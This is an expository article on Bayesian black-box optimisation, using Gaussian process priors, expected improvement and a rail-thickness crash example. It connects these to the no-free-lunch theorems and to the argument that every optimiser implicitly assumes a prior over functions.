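# The choice of prior over functions in Bayesian black-box optimisation

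## Expensive objectives and the Gaussian process model

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best input to an unknown function f, called the objective, when each evaluation is slow or expensive. It starts from a probability distribution over possible functions, called the prior, updates that distribution after each evaluation, and uses the result to choose where to evaluate next. Laboratories use the method to choose experiments, and machine-learning researchers use it to set the hyperparameters of a training run.

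*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes a typical objective as having at most about twenty inputs and no known structure that would make the search easy. Each evaluation returns a single number with no derivatives. The budget is typically a few hundred evaluations, though it can be a few dozen or a few thousand. For materials research, *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual problem as having 5 to 15 variables, with each experiment taking days to weeks and costing hundreds to thousands of dollars.

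Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions*, mention a car-crash simulation that takes twenty hours to run. Trying every combination of ten settings for each of six design variables would take a million runs, or over two thousand years on one computer. For six variables, they would start with 65 runs, which take about 54 days, and then choose each further run based on the earlier results.

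A simplified version of the crash problem, invented here for the arithmetic, has one variable, the thickness x of a steel rail, scaled so that 0 is the thinnest the factory can make and 1 is the thickest. The simulation returns a safety score f(x), where higher is better. The score is scaled so that 0 is what the engineer expected of this kind of car and 1 is one standard deviation better.

### One turn of the loop

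1. The engineer chooses a prior over functions.
2. She runs the simulation at a few well-spread thicknesses.
3. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the results. The outcome is the posterior, a distribution over functions that keeps only those consistent with the data, in proportion to their prior probability.
4. An acquisition function, a rule that turns the posterior into a score for each untried thickness, ranks the candidates.
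5. She runs the simulation at the top-ranked thickness, adds the result to the data and goes back to step 3 until the budget is gone. Then she reports the best thickness she has tried.

Step 4 is itself an optimisation problem, but the acquisition function is usually a formula with known derivatives, and maximising it takes almost no time compared with a twenty-hour run.

*Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012) notes that Bayesian optimisation requires two choices, a prior over functions and an acquisition function. Nearly everyone uses a Gaussian process as the prior.

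### The Gaussian process and its posterior

A Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. For example, under a GP prior, the unknown scores at any five rail thicknesses follow a five-dimensional normal distribution. A mean function and a kernel fully specify a GP. The mean function m(x) gives the expected score at each x before any data. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the prior covariance between the scores at x and x′, and so determines how much we can infer about the score at one thickness from a result at another.

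A common kernel is the squared exponential,

k(x, x′) = exp( −(x − x′)² / 2ℓ² ),

where ℓ is the length-scale, the distance over which function values can differ substantially. Here the prior variance k(x, x) is 1 everywhere. Other kernels build in other assumptions, about roughness for instance, but the way they enter the calculation is the same.

After n evaluations at x₁, …, xₙ with results y₁, …, yₙ, the posterior for f(x) at a new point x is again normal. Without measurement noise its mean and variance are

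μₙ(x) = m(x) + kₙ(x)ᵀ Kₙ⁻¹ (y − m)

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ Kₙ⁻¹ kₙ(x).

The vector y holds the n results and m holds the prior means at the same points, so y − m holds the differences between them. The vector kₙ(x) holds the covariances between f(x) and the n observed values, and Kₙ is the n × n matrix of covariances among those values. Its inverse, Kₙ⁻¹, discounts observations that largely repeat each other. The posterior mean is therefore the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the differences y − m, and the posterior variance is the prior variance minus the part the data explain. For noisy measurements, one adds the noise variance to the diagonal of Kₙ.

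Under a GP with a fixed kernel, the posterior variance at x depends on the kernel and on where the engineer ran the simulation, but not on the results y. A surprising result shifts the mean but leaves the error bars as wide as an unsurprising one would have.

### One run, two priors

Suppose the engineer has done one run, at x = 0, which returned y = 1. She uses a zero mean function and the squared-exponential kernel above. What should she expect at x = 0.5?

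With one observation the matrix is the number 1, and the prediction depends on the prior correlation ρ between f(0) and f(0.5). Garnett (2023) works through the general form of this case in *Bayesian Optimization*. Here y = 1, so the posterior mean, ρ × y, is ρ, and the standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²).

If the length-scale is 0.2, then ρ = exp(−0.25/0.08) = exp(−3.125) = 0.04. The mean at the midpoint is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.999, so she has learned almost nothing about x = 0.5 from the first run. If the length-scale is 1, then ρ = exp(−0.25/2) = exp(−0.125) = 0.88. The mean is 0.88 and the standard deviation is √(1 − 0.78) = 0.47, so the midpoint is probably not much worse than the rail she has already tested, and could easily be better.

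To turn these forecasts into a choice of next run she needs an acquisition function. The most widely used is expected improvement (EI). Let b be the best value found so far. If the next run returns f(x), the gain is f(x) − b when that is positive and zero otherwise, and EI is the average of this gain under the posterior:

EIₙ(x) = (μₙ(x) − b) Φ(z) + σₙ(x) φ(z), with z = (μₙ(x) − b) / σₙ(x).

Φ is the standard normal distribution function (the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z) and φ is its density. Where σₙ(x) = 0, as at points already evaluated, EI is the positive part of μₙ(x) − b, which is zero at those points. Jones and his co-authors give the same formula for minimisation. The formula in Frazier's tutorial agrees with this one only when μₙ(x) is below b, and gives too small a value when μₙ(x) is above b.

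EI rises with the mean at rate Φ(z) and with the standard deviation at rate φ(z). At the midpoint with length-scale 1, these rates are nearly equal, at 0.40 and 0.39. With length-scale 0.2 they are 0.17 and 0.25, so a small increase in the standard deviation raises EI more than an equal increase in the mean.

A second rule is the upper confidence bound, which scores each point by

UCBₙ(x) = μₙ(x) + β σₙ(x),

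an optimistic guess at the value there. The multiplier β sets how optimistic. Garnett reports that users most often want a bound that the true value stays under with probability about 0.999, which for a normal distribution means β of about 3.1. The table uses β = 2.

| After one run, y = 1 at x = 0 | Length-scale 0.2 | Length-scale 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean at x = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Posterior standard deviation at x = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
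| EI at x = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Next run under EI | x = 0.18 | x = 0.89 |
| Next run under UCB, β = 2 | x = 0.25 | x = 1 |

Both columns use the same observation, and each row uses the same acquisition function. Only the prior differs between columns, and changing it moves the next twenty-hour run from one end of the range to the other. With a single observation, EI depends on x only through ρ and peaks where ρ is about 0.67. For this kernel, that is always 0.89 length-scales from the first point, so the length-scale alone determines the step size.

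The prior does not always matter this much. If the first run had returned −1, a poor score, EI would increase with distance from x = 0 under both priors, so the second run would be at x = 1.

More data can also widen the gap between the two models' forecasts. If the engineer runs x = 1 next and gets 1 again, the model with length-scale 1 gives each result a weight of 0.55 at the midpoint. Its forecast there is 1.10, higher than at either end, with a standard deviation of 0.17. With length-scale 0.2, the forecast is 0.09 with a standard deviation of 1.00. A third run at the midpoint would help distinguish the models, since a score of 0 would be unremarkable under the short length-scale but more than six standard deviations from the forecast under the long one.

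### What EI ignores, and how to keep score

*Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (Bull, 2011) derives EI as the optimal choice when only one evaluation remains and the point finally reported must be one already evaluated. EI is no longer optimal when more evaluations remain, but the optimal strategy must then average over every possible future result, and the computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of evaluations left.

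EI explores even though it looks only one step ahead. Jones and colleagues show this by minimising a one-dimensional function, starting from five evaluations, most of them near x = 2. The fitted curve has its minimum at x = 2.8, which is only a local minimum of the true function. Repeatedly evaluating at the minimum of the fitted curve would only refine the estimate of that local minimum. EI is also highest at 2.8 at first, with a lower peak at 8.3. After an evaluation at 2.8, the uncertainty there falls sharply and EI is highest at 8.8, on the other side of the range.

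Regret measures how far a search falls short of the best possible value. Simple regret is the gap between that value and the best value found, while cumulative regret is the sum of the gaps at every evaluation. If the best possible crash score is 1.6 and three runs return 1.0, 0.2 and 1.4, simple regret is 0.2 and cumulative regret is 0.6 + 1.4 + 0.2 = 2.2. The engineer cares about simple regret, because only the best design found will be used. Cumulative regret suits cases where each trial has consequences, such as a sequence of medical treatments. Simple regret can never exceed the average regret per evaluation, so if a method's average regret shrinks to zero, its simple regret does too.

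Garnett illustrates the pace of the search with a simulated objective on an interval 30 length-scales wide, starting from three observations. EI came within a fifth of a length-scale of the maximum on its 19th step, after spending the first ten around a local peak that was already known. UCB at the 0.999 level came that close on its 15th. This is one function, so it does not rank the two rules. The test was also about as favourable as possible, because Garnett drew the function from the same GP that served as the prior.

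### Where the method came from

Harold Kushner published the first version of this method in two papers, in 1962 and 1964, on maximising a function of one variable from noisy measurements. He used a Gaussian process model and proposed both an upper confidence bound and a rule that maximises the probability of beating the current best by some margin. He thought the optimal plan was impossible to compute, and he suspected that a cruder rule might do better in practice because his model of the objective was sometimes too general. Garnett connects that suspicion to misspecification, a mismatch between the prior and the objective, because errors in the model do less harm to a rule that relies on it less.

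The next work came from the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Many authors, including Bull and Frazier, credit EI to Mockus, who wrote a series of papers and two books on the subject. Garnett went back to the original papers and disagrees, because Šaltenis had published EI in 1971, a year before Mockus's first paper, and had tested it on a mainframe on problems with up to 32 variables. Mockus's own rule scored an evaluation by the expected increase in the maximum of the posterior mean over the whole domain, which coincides with EI for two simple models he favoured.

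Jones and colleagues brought EI to a wide audience in 1998, when computers could handle the computation. They also insisted on checking the model before relying on it, by predicting each observation from the rest. Machine learning researchers took up the method after 2012, when Snoek and colleagues used it to find better neural network settings than experts had chosen by hand.

Checks by Jones and his co-authors show why the first step of the loop matters. They fitted the same kind of GP to two standard test functions at the same 21 points. For one function, the fitted contours were so close to the true ones that some people did not notice a difference. For the other, predictions at points left out of the fit barely tracked the true values, and one missed by about four standard errors. Taking logarithms of the outputs brought the errors to the size the model predicted, but the function remained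 hard to predict.

With 21 points there is at least something to check, but a single score of 1 at x = 0 cannot distinguish between length-scales of 0.2 and 1, because it is exactly as probable under both. *Information-theoretic Bayesian Optimization* (2025) lists the mean function, the kernel and the kernel's adjustable numbers, or hyperparameters, as the places where outside knowledge can enter, but the list does not supply that knowledge. Serafino (2013), in *No Free Lunch Theorem and Bayesian probability theory*, argues that every black-box optimiser needs a prior over functions, even if its designers never wrote one down. If he is right, the engineer has to choose a number like 0.2 or 1, and she has to get it from somewhere other than her first result.

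## The no-free-lunch theorem as a statement about priors

Some search methods, such as hill climbing, have no length-scale for the engineer to choose. Hill climbing tries the neighbours of the current thickness, moves to the one with the best score and repeats, without using a probability distribution. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, averaged over all possible objectives, hill climbing does no better than trying thicknesses at random, and neither does any other method. If the engineer prefers one method to another, her reason therefore has to include some view about which objectives are likely. The theorem first appeared in Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, a Santa Fe Institute report of February 1995.

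### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose there are N possible inputs and v possible outputs, both finite. Any search on a digital computer meets this condition, since it stores each number in a fixed number of bits. An objective assigns one output to each input, so there are vᴺ possible objectives. If the factory can make 101 thicknesses, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the simulation returns one of ten scores, there are 10¹⁰¹ possible objectives.

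A search rule takes the points evaluated so far, with their results, and returns a point that it has not evaluated yet. The definition excludes repeats because a rule could otherwise lose a comparison just by wasting evaluations on old points. Many practical methods revisit points, so Wolpert and Macready count only the distinct ones. With that convention, the definition covers evolutionary algorithms, hill climbing and Bayesian optimisation. It leaves out methods such as branch and bound, which use the structure of the objective over partial solutions, and it ignores computing time.

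Run a rule A for m evaluations on an objective f and write down the results in order, y₁, …, yₘ. The theorem states that for any two rules A and B, and any sequence of results,

Σ_f P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, A) = Σ_f P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, B).

The sum gives equal weight to all vᴺ objectives. For deterministic rules, each term is 1 if the rule gets that sequence on f and 0 otherwise, so each side of the equation is the number of objectives on which its rule gets that sequence.

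Each sequence of results is equally common under every rule, so any score computed from the sequence, such as the best value found, has the same distribution under every rule. Average regret is also the same, because the best possible value does not depend on the rule.

### Three inputs and two evaluations

The smallest interesting case has three ordered inputs, a, b and c, and two outputs, 0 and 1. For example, the inputs could be three rail thicknesses, each of which fails (0) or passes (1) a crash test. An engineer can run only two tests and wants to find a pass. Rule A tests a and then b, and Rule B tests a and then c. The table lists all eight objectives by their values at a, b and c, so 011 is the objective where a fails and b and c pass.

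| Objective | Results under A | Results under B | Changes of value from a to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 2 |
| 011 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| 110 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

Each rule finds a pass on six of the eight. Rule A misses on 000 and 001, and rule B on 000 and 010. The rules match in more than their totals, because each of the four possible sequences of results appears exactly twice in each column.

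Most people would still choose rule B, because if a fails, its neighbour b will probably fail too, which makes c the better choice. This assumes that neighbouring thicknesses behave alike. Six of the eight objectives fit that assumption, changing value at most once along the range, and on those rule B succeeds five times and rule A four. On the other two, 010 and 101, which change value twice, rule A succeeds both times and rule B once, so each rule succeeds on six objectives in total.

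A rule that uses earlier results to choose the next test does no better or worse. Suppose the engineer tests a, then tests b if a passes or c if a fails. She again finds a pass on six objectives, and each sequence of results again occurs on two objectives.

### Why the counts must agree

The general proof only requires counting the objectives that produce a given sequence y₁, …, yₘ under a deterministic rule. The rule picks its first point before it has any data, so that point is the same for every objective, and the objective must take the value y₁ there. Given y₁, the second point is also fixed and differs from the first, and the objective must take the value y₂ there. After m steps, the sequence has fixed the objective's values at m distinct points. The objective can take any of v values at each of the other N − m points, so exactly vᴺ⁻ᵐ objectives produce the sequence.

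That number does not depend on the rule. Another rule would visit other points, so a different set of objectives would produce the sequence, but the set would be the same size. In the example v is 2, N is 3 and m is 2, so each sequence comes from 2¹ = 2 objectives. With 101 thicknesses, ten scores and five runs, every possible sequence of five scores comes from 10⁹⁶ objectives, whichever five thicknesses the engineer chose and however she chose them. The same holds for a rule that makes random choices, because it is a mixture of deterministic rules and its count is an average of their equal counts.

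The argument depends on both conditions. If the rule could repeat a point, the second value might contradict the first, and no objective could produce that sequence. If there were infinitely many inputs or outputs, there would be infinitely many objectives, and the counting would fail.

Wolpert and Macready prove the theorem by induction on m. Among the objectives that agree with the first m results, an equal share takes each of the v values at the next new point, wherever that point is. Each new result therefore divides the number of objectives that still agree by v, and past results have no bearing on future ones. Toussaint (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, a lecture for students of optimisation, calls the theorem almost trivial and says the only difficulty is interpreting it.

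### The uniform average as a prior

Giving every objective the same weight means adopting a prior over functions in which each has probability 1/vᴺ. This probability is a product of N factors of 1/v, one for each input, so the objective's values at different inputs are independent, and each is equally likely to be any of the v outputs.

Under the uniform prior, the posterior at each untested point equals the prior there, however many points the engineer tests. Suppose she tests a and it fails. Four objectives remain, 000, 001, 010 and 011, each with probability 1/4. The chance that b passes is still 1/2, and so is the chance that c passes.

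Now suppose she puts probability 1/6 on each of the six objectives that change value at most once, and zero on the other two. After a failure at a, only 000, 001 and 011 remain. One of them passes at b and two pass at c, so the probabilities of passing are now 1/3 and 2/3, and she has a reason to test c next. The test and its result were the same in both cases, so the prior alone determined whether the result helped her choose the next test.

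In *The Bayesian Search Game*, Toussaint proved the connection in both directions. If the values at different points are independent draws from one common distribution, then every rule that avoids repeats receives independent draws from that distribution. Conversely, if every such rule receives independent draws from one common distribution, then so does a rule that visits any chosen set of points in a fixed order, so the objective's values at those points are independent draws from that distribution.

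Wolpert and Macready note that the theorem holds for any prior under which the values at different points are independent and have the same distribution, whether or not that distribution is uniform. A prior that gives each thickness an independent 90 per cent chance of failing is therefore no more help than one that gives each a 50 per cent chance.

The theorem needs slightly less than independence. Suppose the engineer knows that exactly one of the three thicknesses passes. A failure at a then raises the chance of a pass at b from 1/3 to 1/2, but it raises the chance at c by the same amount. She still has no reason to prefer one to the other, and rules A and B both succeed with probability 2/3. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, for a set of equally likely objectives, the theorem holds exactly when shuffling the inputs of any objective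 in the set always gives an objective in the set.

### The limit of a shrinking length-scale

A Gaussian process can express the same state of belief. Under the squared-exponential kernel, the correlation between the scores at two points a fixed distance apart goes to zero as the length-scale ℓ shrinks to zero. Scores are jointly normal under a GP, so zero correlation makes them independent. On a finite grid of thicknesses, the limiting prior therefore makes all the scores independent draws from one normal distribution.

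As ℓ goes to zero, the covariances kₙ(x) between an untested point and the tested ones vanish. The weighted sum in the posterior mean and the term subtracted from the prior variance therefore vanish too, leaving only the prior mean and prior variance at the untested point.

The next table uses the same 101 thicknesses, with one run at x = 0 that returned 1. For three very short length-scales, it gives the forecast at the neighbouring thickness, x = 0.01, and the EI there and at a thickness far away.

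| Length-scale | Posterior mean at x = 0.01 | Standard deviation at x = 0.01 | EI at x = 0.01 | EI at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.159 | 0.083 |
| 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.105 | 0.083 |
| 0.002 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With a length-scale of 0.01, the good result at x = 0 still makes its neighbour about twice as attractive as a distant thickness. At 0.002 that preference has gone. EI is 0.083 at all hundred untested thicknesses and the upper confidence bound is flat as well, so the engineer might as well choose the next thickness at random. The software would still produce recommendations, and nothing in the output would mark them as arbitrary.

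Search rules are not equivalent when the length-scale is well above zero. Toussaint drew 10,000 functions from a GP with a length-scale of 0.5 on an interval of length 2 and let several rules evaluate each function ten times. A greedy rule, which always evaluates where the posterior mean is highest, ended on average 0.63 below the maximum, while an upper confidence bound with multiplier 2 ended 0.004 below it. Both rules used the right prior, so the gap comes entirely from how well each one exploited the correlations between function values. If those values had been independent, any two rules that avoided repeats would have performed equally well on average.

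### Performance as alignment

Between a uniform prior and a very informative one lie all the priors anyone would hold, and one formula covers them all. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, puts it at the centre of the subject and treats the theorem as a consequence. Let φ be some level of performance, such as "found a pass within two tests". The probability that rule A reaches it in m evaluations is

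P(φ | A, m) = Σ_f P(f) D_A(f),

where P(f) is the prior probability of the objective f, and D_A(f) is the probability that rule A reaches φ when the objective is f. The sum is an inner product of two lists of numbers, with one entry in each list for every objective. The list D_A depends on the search rule and on nothing in the world, and the list P depends on the world and not at all on the rule. A rule performs well to the extent that its large entries fall on objectives with high probability, which Wolpert describes as the rule being aligned with P(f).

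In the example, with the objectives in the order 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111, the two lists are

D_A = (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and D_B = (0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

They differ only in the entries for 001 and 010, so rule B's advantage over rule A is P(001) − P(010).

| Prior over the eight objectives | Rule A finds a pass | Rule B finds a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 on each | 0.75 | 0.75 |
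| 0.15 on each with at most one change, 0.05 on 010 and 101 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 1/6 on each with at most one change, 0 on 010 and 101 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| The 1/6 prior with b and c swapped | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Wolpert and Macready also interpret the formula geometrically, treating each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per objective, eight in this case. Every deterministic rule that tests two different points succeeds on six objectives, so its arrow has six entries of 1 and a length of √6. The uniform prior points along the diagonal, where all entries are equal. The cosine of the angle between the diagonal and any such rule's arrow is 6/(√6 × √8) = 0.87, so the angle is always 30 degrees. The rules' arrows therefore all lie on a cone around the diagonal, and the uniform prior favours none of them. If the prior moves off the diagonal, the rules on the side it moves towards gain and those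 opposite lose.

This suggests writing down P(f) and then finding the rule best aligned with it. Wolpert and Macready thought both steps were often very hard. They gave the example of the travelling salesman problem, where years of research have produced algorithms well suited to the instances researchers care about, but it is hard to say what distribution over instances those algorithms fit. Bayesian optimisation follows the two steps more literally than most methods. The user states P(f) as a Gaussian process, and an acquisition function such as EI is used in place of the optimal rule.

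### Serafino's argument that a prior is inevitable

Serafino matches the terms of the theorem to those of Bayesian statistics. Restricting attention to a class of objectives corresponds to adopting a prior, and looking for the optimum corresponds to inferring a model of the function from the data. If all objectives are equally likely, no algorithm beats random search, and the Bayesian counterpart is that the data support no inference about the function at unseen points. Both results hold because a finite sample is compatible with functions that disagree everywhere else, so choosing among them requires something other than the sample. Serafino concludes that the choice of a prior is "a critical and inevitable step in every black-box optimization".

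I think the correspondence is right, except that Serafino equates a uniform distribution over functions with having no prior. A uniform distribution is a prior, and it implies some very confident beliefs. Suppose each of the 101 thicknesses either passes or fails. Under the uniform prior, each of the 100 neighbouring pairs differs with probability 1/2, so the engineer should expect about 50 switches between pass and fail along the range, give or take 10. She should put the chance of at most one switch at 202 in 2¹⁰¹, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. An engineer who knew nothing about crash tests would not be that sure that the outcome switches back and forth.

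A prior is inevitable only in a limited sense. The engineer can run a hill climber without holding any belief about objectives, and it may do well. If it does, the inner-product formula implies that its list was aligned with the distribution her problem came from, whether or not anyone intended this. But without a prior, she cannot give a reason for expecting it to do well. Choosing a rule also does not commit her to a complete prior. If she prefers B to A, that shows only that she thinks 001 is more likely than 010.

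A practitioner could instead use the data to choose a model, but Wolpert argues that this also rests on an assumption about which functions occur. Nearly everyone shares that assumption, he says, but nobody has managed to write it down. Jones and his co-authors checked their model by predicting each observation from the rest. A natural extension, called cross-validation, is to try several models and keep the one that predicts best. Wolpert compares a scientist who does this with one who keeps the model that predicts worst. He does not recommend the second method, but averaged over all possible functions, its predictions at new points are just as good. This follows from a related theorem about prediction, which Wolpert proved before the one about search and which needs some extra conditions on how errors are scored.

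### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is often read as a claim that no optimiser is better than any other, and many people object, correctly, that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible functions. Wolpert and Macready made the same point, writing that no class of problems a practitioner faces will have a flat prior and that they chose the uniform distribution for theoretical reasons. Wolpert later insisted that the theorems should not be read "as advocating such a distribution".

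The engineer also cannot choose a rule just from learning that the prior is not uniform, because she needs to know in which direction it departs from uniform. The priors in the last two rows of the table are both far from uniform, but they favour opposite rules by the same margin. Every prior over the eight objectives has a mirror image, with b and c swapped, that reverses the comparison between A and B. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) gives the general result that, loosely speaking, as many priors favour one algorithm over another as the reverse. Structure in the problem helps only if the engineer knows what the structure is and picks a rule that uses it.

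Two rules with equal average performance can still differ on individual objectives. Wolpert and Macready construct two rules, on three inputs and three outputs, where the first beats the second by two units on one objective and never loses by that much on any other. The second makes up the difference through smaller wins. Someone who feared one large loss more than several small ones could reasonably prefer the first rule without any view about which objectives are likely.

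Under the uniform prior, any search rule is likely to find a good design within a modest number of runs, because every score is equally common. If the engineer makes 65 runs at different thicknesses, chosen by any rule, the chance that none of them lands in the top 5 per cent of the score scale is 0.95⁶⁵, or less than 4 per cent. With a fine scale from 0 to 1, the best of m runs averages m/(m + 1), which is 0.985 for 65 runs. Wolpert and Macready propose this average as a benchmark, since a rule whose best score climbs no faster is doing no better than it would on a randomly chosen function. Real design problems are usually harder because good designs are rarer, but they are also more predictable because similar designs tend to have similar scores.

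Some search rules can also outperform others under priors that don't assume smoothness. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) shows this for a prior that assumes some unknown computer program generated the objective.

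## Where the theorem stops, and what every optimiser still assumes

Many researchers accept the counting argument behind the no-free-lunch theorem but deny that it matters for the problems they solve. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (McDermott, 2019) collects their arguments for users of metaheuristics, general-purpose search methods such as genetic algorithms. Several of these arguments establish that the theorem's condition fails for real objectives, but not which search rule benefits from that or by how much.

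### Shuffling the inputs

A set of objectives is closed under permutation if shuffling any member's scores among the inputs always gives an objective in the set. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that, when the objectives in a set are equally likely, the theorem holds if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

Igel and Toussaint extended this to unequal probabilities. Two objectives belong to the same class if they take the same values equally often. The theorem then holds exactly when all objectives within a class have the same probability. For three thicknesses that each pass or fail, the classes are {000}, {001, 010, 100}, {011, 101, 110} and {111}. Whatever the engineer believes about how many rails pass, no rule beats another as long as she has no view about which ones.

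Whenever functions in the same class have different probabilities, some rule has an advantage. For example, if 001 is likelier than 010, an engineer who tests a, then b, then c will see fail, fail, pass more often than one who tests a, then c, then b.

A Gaussian process on the 101 thicknesses meets the condition only if all scores have the same mean and variance and all pairs have the same covariance. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 for every pair. After a score of 1 at x = 0, the forecast is 0.5 at each of the other hundred thicknesses, with a standard deviation of 0.87, and EI is 0.15 at all of them. The engineer has learned that this car is probably better than she expected, but not where to run the next simulation. With a kernel that falls with distance, EI is no longer the same at every thickness. If the length-scale is 0.2, the correlation is 0.999 between neighbouring thicknesses and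 0.04 between thicknesses 0.5 apart.

A limit on steepness also breaks the condition. Suppose scores run from 0 to 9, and the engineer is sure that one step of 0.01 never changes the score by more than 2. A single objective may still include both a 0 and a 9. Shuffling that objective can put the 0 next to the 9, which creates a jump she has ruled out, so her set of objectives is not closed under shuffling. Igel and Toussaint prove this for any definition of neighbouring inputs that makes some pairs neighbours and others not. They prove a similar result for a limit on the number of local minima.

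They also count closed sets. Only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of objectives on three pass-or-fail thicknesses are closed, and only 31 of 65,535 on four thicknesses. This is weak evidence about real problems, because the count treats all sets as equally likely and nobody picks a problem that way. The steepness argument is better because it starts from what the engineer believes about rails.

When the condition fails, some rule beats another under some way of scoring the results, but perhaps not the one she cares about. Suppose 001, 010, 100 and 011 each have probability 1/4. This set is not closed, because it contains 011 but not 101, yet every rule that tests two of the three thicknesses finds a pass with probability 3/4. It misses only when the single pass is at the untested thickness. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter note in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that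 such ties on one measure are to be expected.

The gain can also be too small to matter, as with the length-scale of 0.002 that left EI flat. At that length-scale, neighbouring thicknesses have a correlation of about 0.000004, which breaks the condition but is too weak to help choose the next run.

### Continuous inputs

Thickness is a continuous quantity, so the theorem's counting proof does not cover it. In 2007, Anne Auger and Olivier Teytaud concluded that no-free-lunch theorems fail on continuous domains. In *No-Free-Lunch theorems in the continuum* (2015), Alabert, Berti and colleagues give a simpler argument that also corrects Auger and Teytaud's.

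They start with two priors over functions on the interval from 0 to 1 under which all rules tie. In one, the scores at all points are independent draws from the same distribution. In the other, the objective is a constant of unknown value. They then require the prior to be measurable, a technical condition that, roughly, makes it meaningful to average an objective over an interval. GPs with continuous sample functions meet this condition.

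Independent draws do not extend usefully from a finite set of points to an interval. The average of n independent scores with variance 1 has variance 1/n, so an average over the infinitely many points of an interval would have variance zero. If the average over every interval is certain to equal the mean, the objective equals its mean almost everywhere, which leaves no randomness.

The main theorem covers every measurable prior with finite variance. If all rules tie under such a prior, every pair of scores must have the same correlation, whatever the distance between the points. Measurability makes the correlation approach 1 as the points get closer, so it must be 1 at every distance. The scores at any two points are then equal, which means the objective is an unknown constant and there is nothing to search for.

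Auger and Teytaud missed the constant case because their definition assumes that a "proper median" exists, which rules that case out. Alabert and colleagues still consider the theorem correct, but they found a gap in its proof, where Auger and Teytaud confuse the randomness of the objective with that of the search rule.

Rowe, Vose and Wright (2009), in *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch*, blame the failure on the use of probability and restate the theorem as a fact about sets. For any two rules and any objective, the second rule gets the same results on some other objective as the first rule got on the original. With some technical qualifications, this holds for infinite sets too.

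An example from Alabert and colleagues shows the difference. The score at every point is an independent fair coin flip, except at one point where the chance of a 1 is only 1/3. The possible objectives are all the functions with values 0 and 1, and they form a closed set. But a rule that starts at the odd point is less likely to see a 1 on its first evaluation than a rule that starts elsewhere. An engineer deciding where to spend twenty hours needs the probabilities, so the probabilistic version is the one relevant to her.

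Even so, the engineer may be unable to use the free lunch on a continuous domain. Suppose the GP again has a length-scale of 0.002, but any thickness between 0 and 1 is allowed. After a score of 1 at x = 0, EI is 0.16 at x = 0.0018 and 0.083 almost everywhere else. The free lunch exists only within a few thousandths of an old run, and a factory that works in steps of 0.01 cannot make a rail that close. If the engineer instead spread 65 runs evenly over the range, the scores would be practically independent. Toussaint likewise says that the theorem's message still holds on continuous domains if one excludes near-repeats as well as repeats.

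### A prior that favours short programs

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter object to the uniform prior because nearly all of its weight lies on objectives without any pattern, which nobody can describe more briefly than by listing their values. They suggest assuming instead that an unknown computer program generated the objective, with each bit of the program chosen by a coin toss. The result is the universal prior, which gives an objective f a probability roughly proportional to 2^(−K(f)), where K(f), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs f's values.

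Their proof that this prior gives a free lunch uses needles, which are objectives equal to 1 at one input and 0 everywhere else. All needles take the same values equally often, so the theorem requires them to be equally likely. The shortest program for the needle at the first input has the same length however many inputs there are. But with 2²⁰ inputs, about a million, there are fewer programs shorter than 19 bits than there are needles, so at least one needle needs 19 bits or more. In a large enough search space, some needles are therefore less likely than the one at the first input, and the theorem's condition fails. Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result ...*, had reached a similar result under more technical conditions.

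Needles are also why the free lunch is small. A program for a needle only has to state the position of the 1, which takes about 20 bits for a million inputs, whereas a typical pass-or-fail objective needs about a million bits. The universal prior therefore gives needles as a group a probability that does not vanish as the search space grows. Every 0 looks the same, so any non-repeating rule takes (N + 1)/2 evaluations on average to find a needle when all N positions are equally likely. If needles have a total probability of at least 0.001, spread evenly over the positions, finding the maximum takes at least 500 evaluations on average for a million inputs and 500,000 for a billion. The expected number grows in proportion to N, as it does for random search.

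A second argument applies to rules that a computer can carry out. A short program can simulate such a rule on every objective and output the one on which it does worst. That objective is therefore simple, and its probability does not shrink with N.

These bounds matter less in practice than they seem to. If the program for the search rule is 100 bits long, the second argument's constant is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and Everitt and colleagues say the growth is then mainly of theoretical importance. The bounds also apply to the average time to find the exact maximum, which a rare but very long search can dominate. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a needle would hardly matter to an engineer who wants a good rail within 65 runs. The result does show that a simple objective can be hard to search, so a preference for simplicity cannot replace an assumption like smoothness, under which a good score at one point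 is evidence about the scores nearby.

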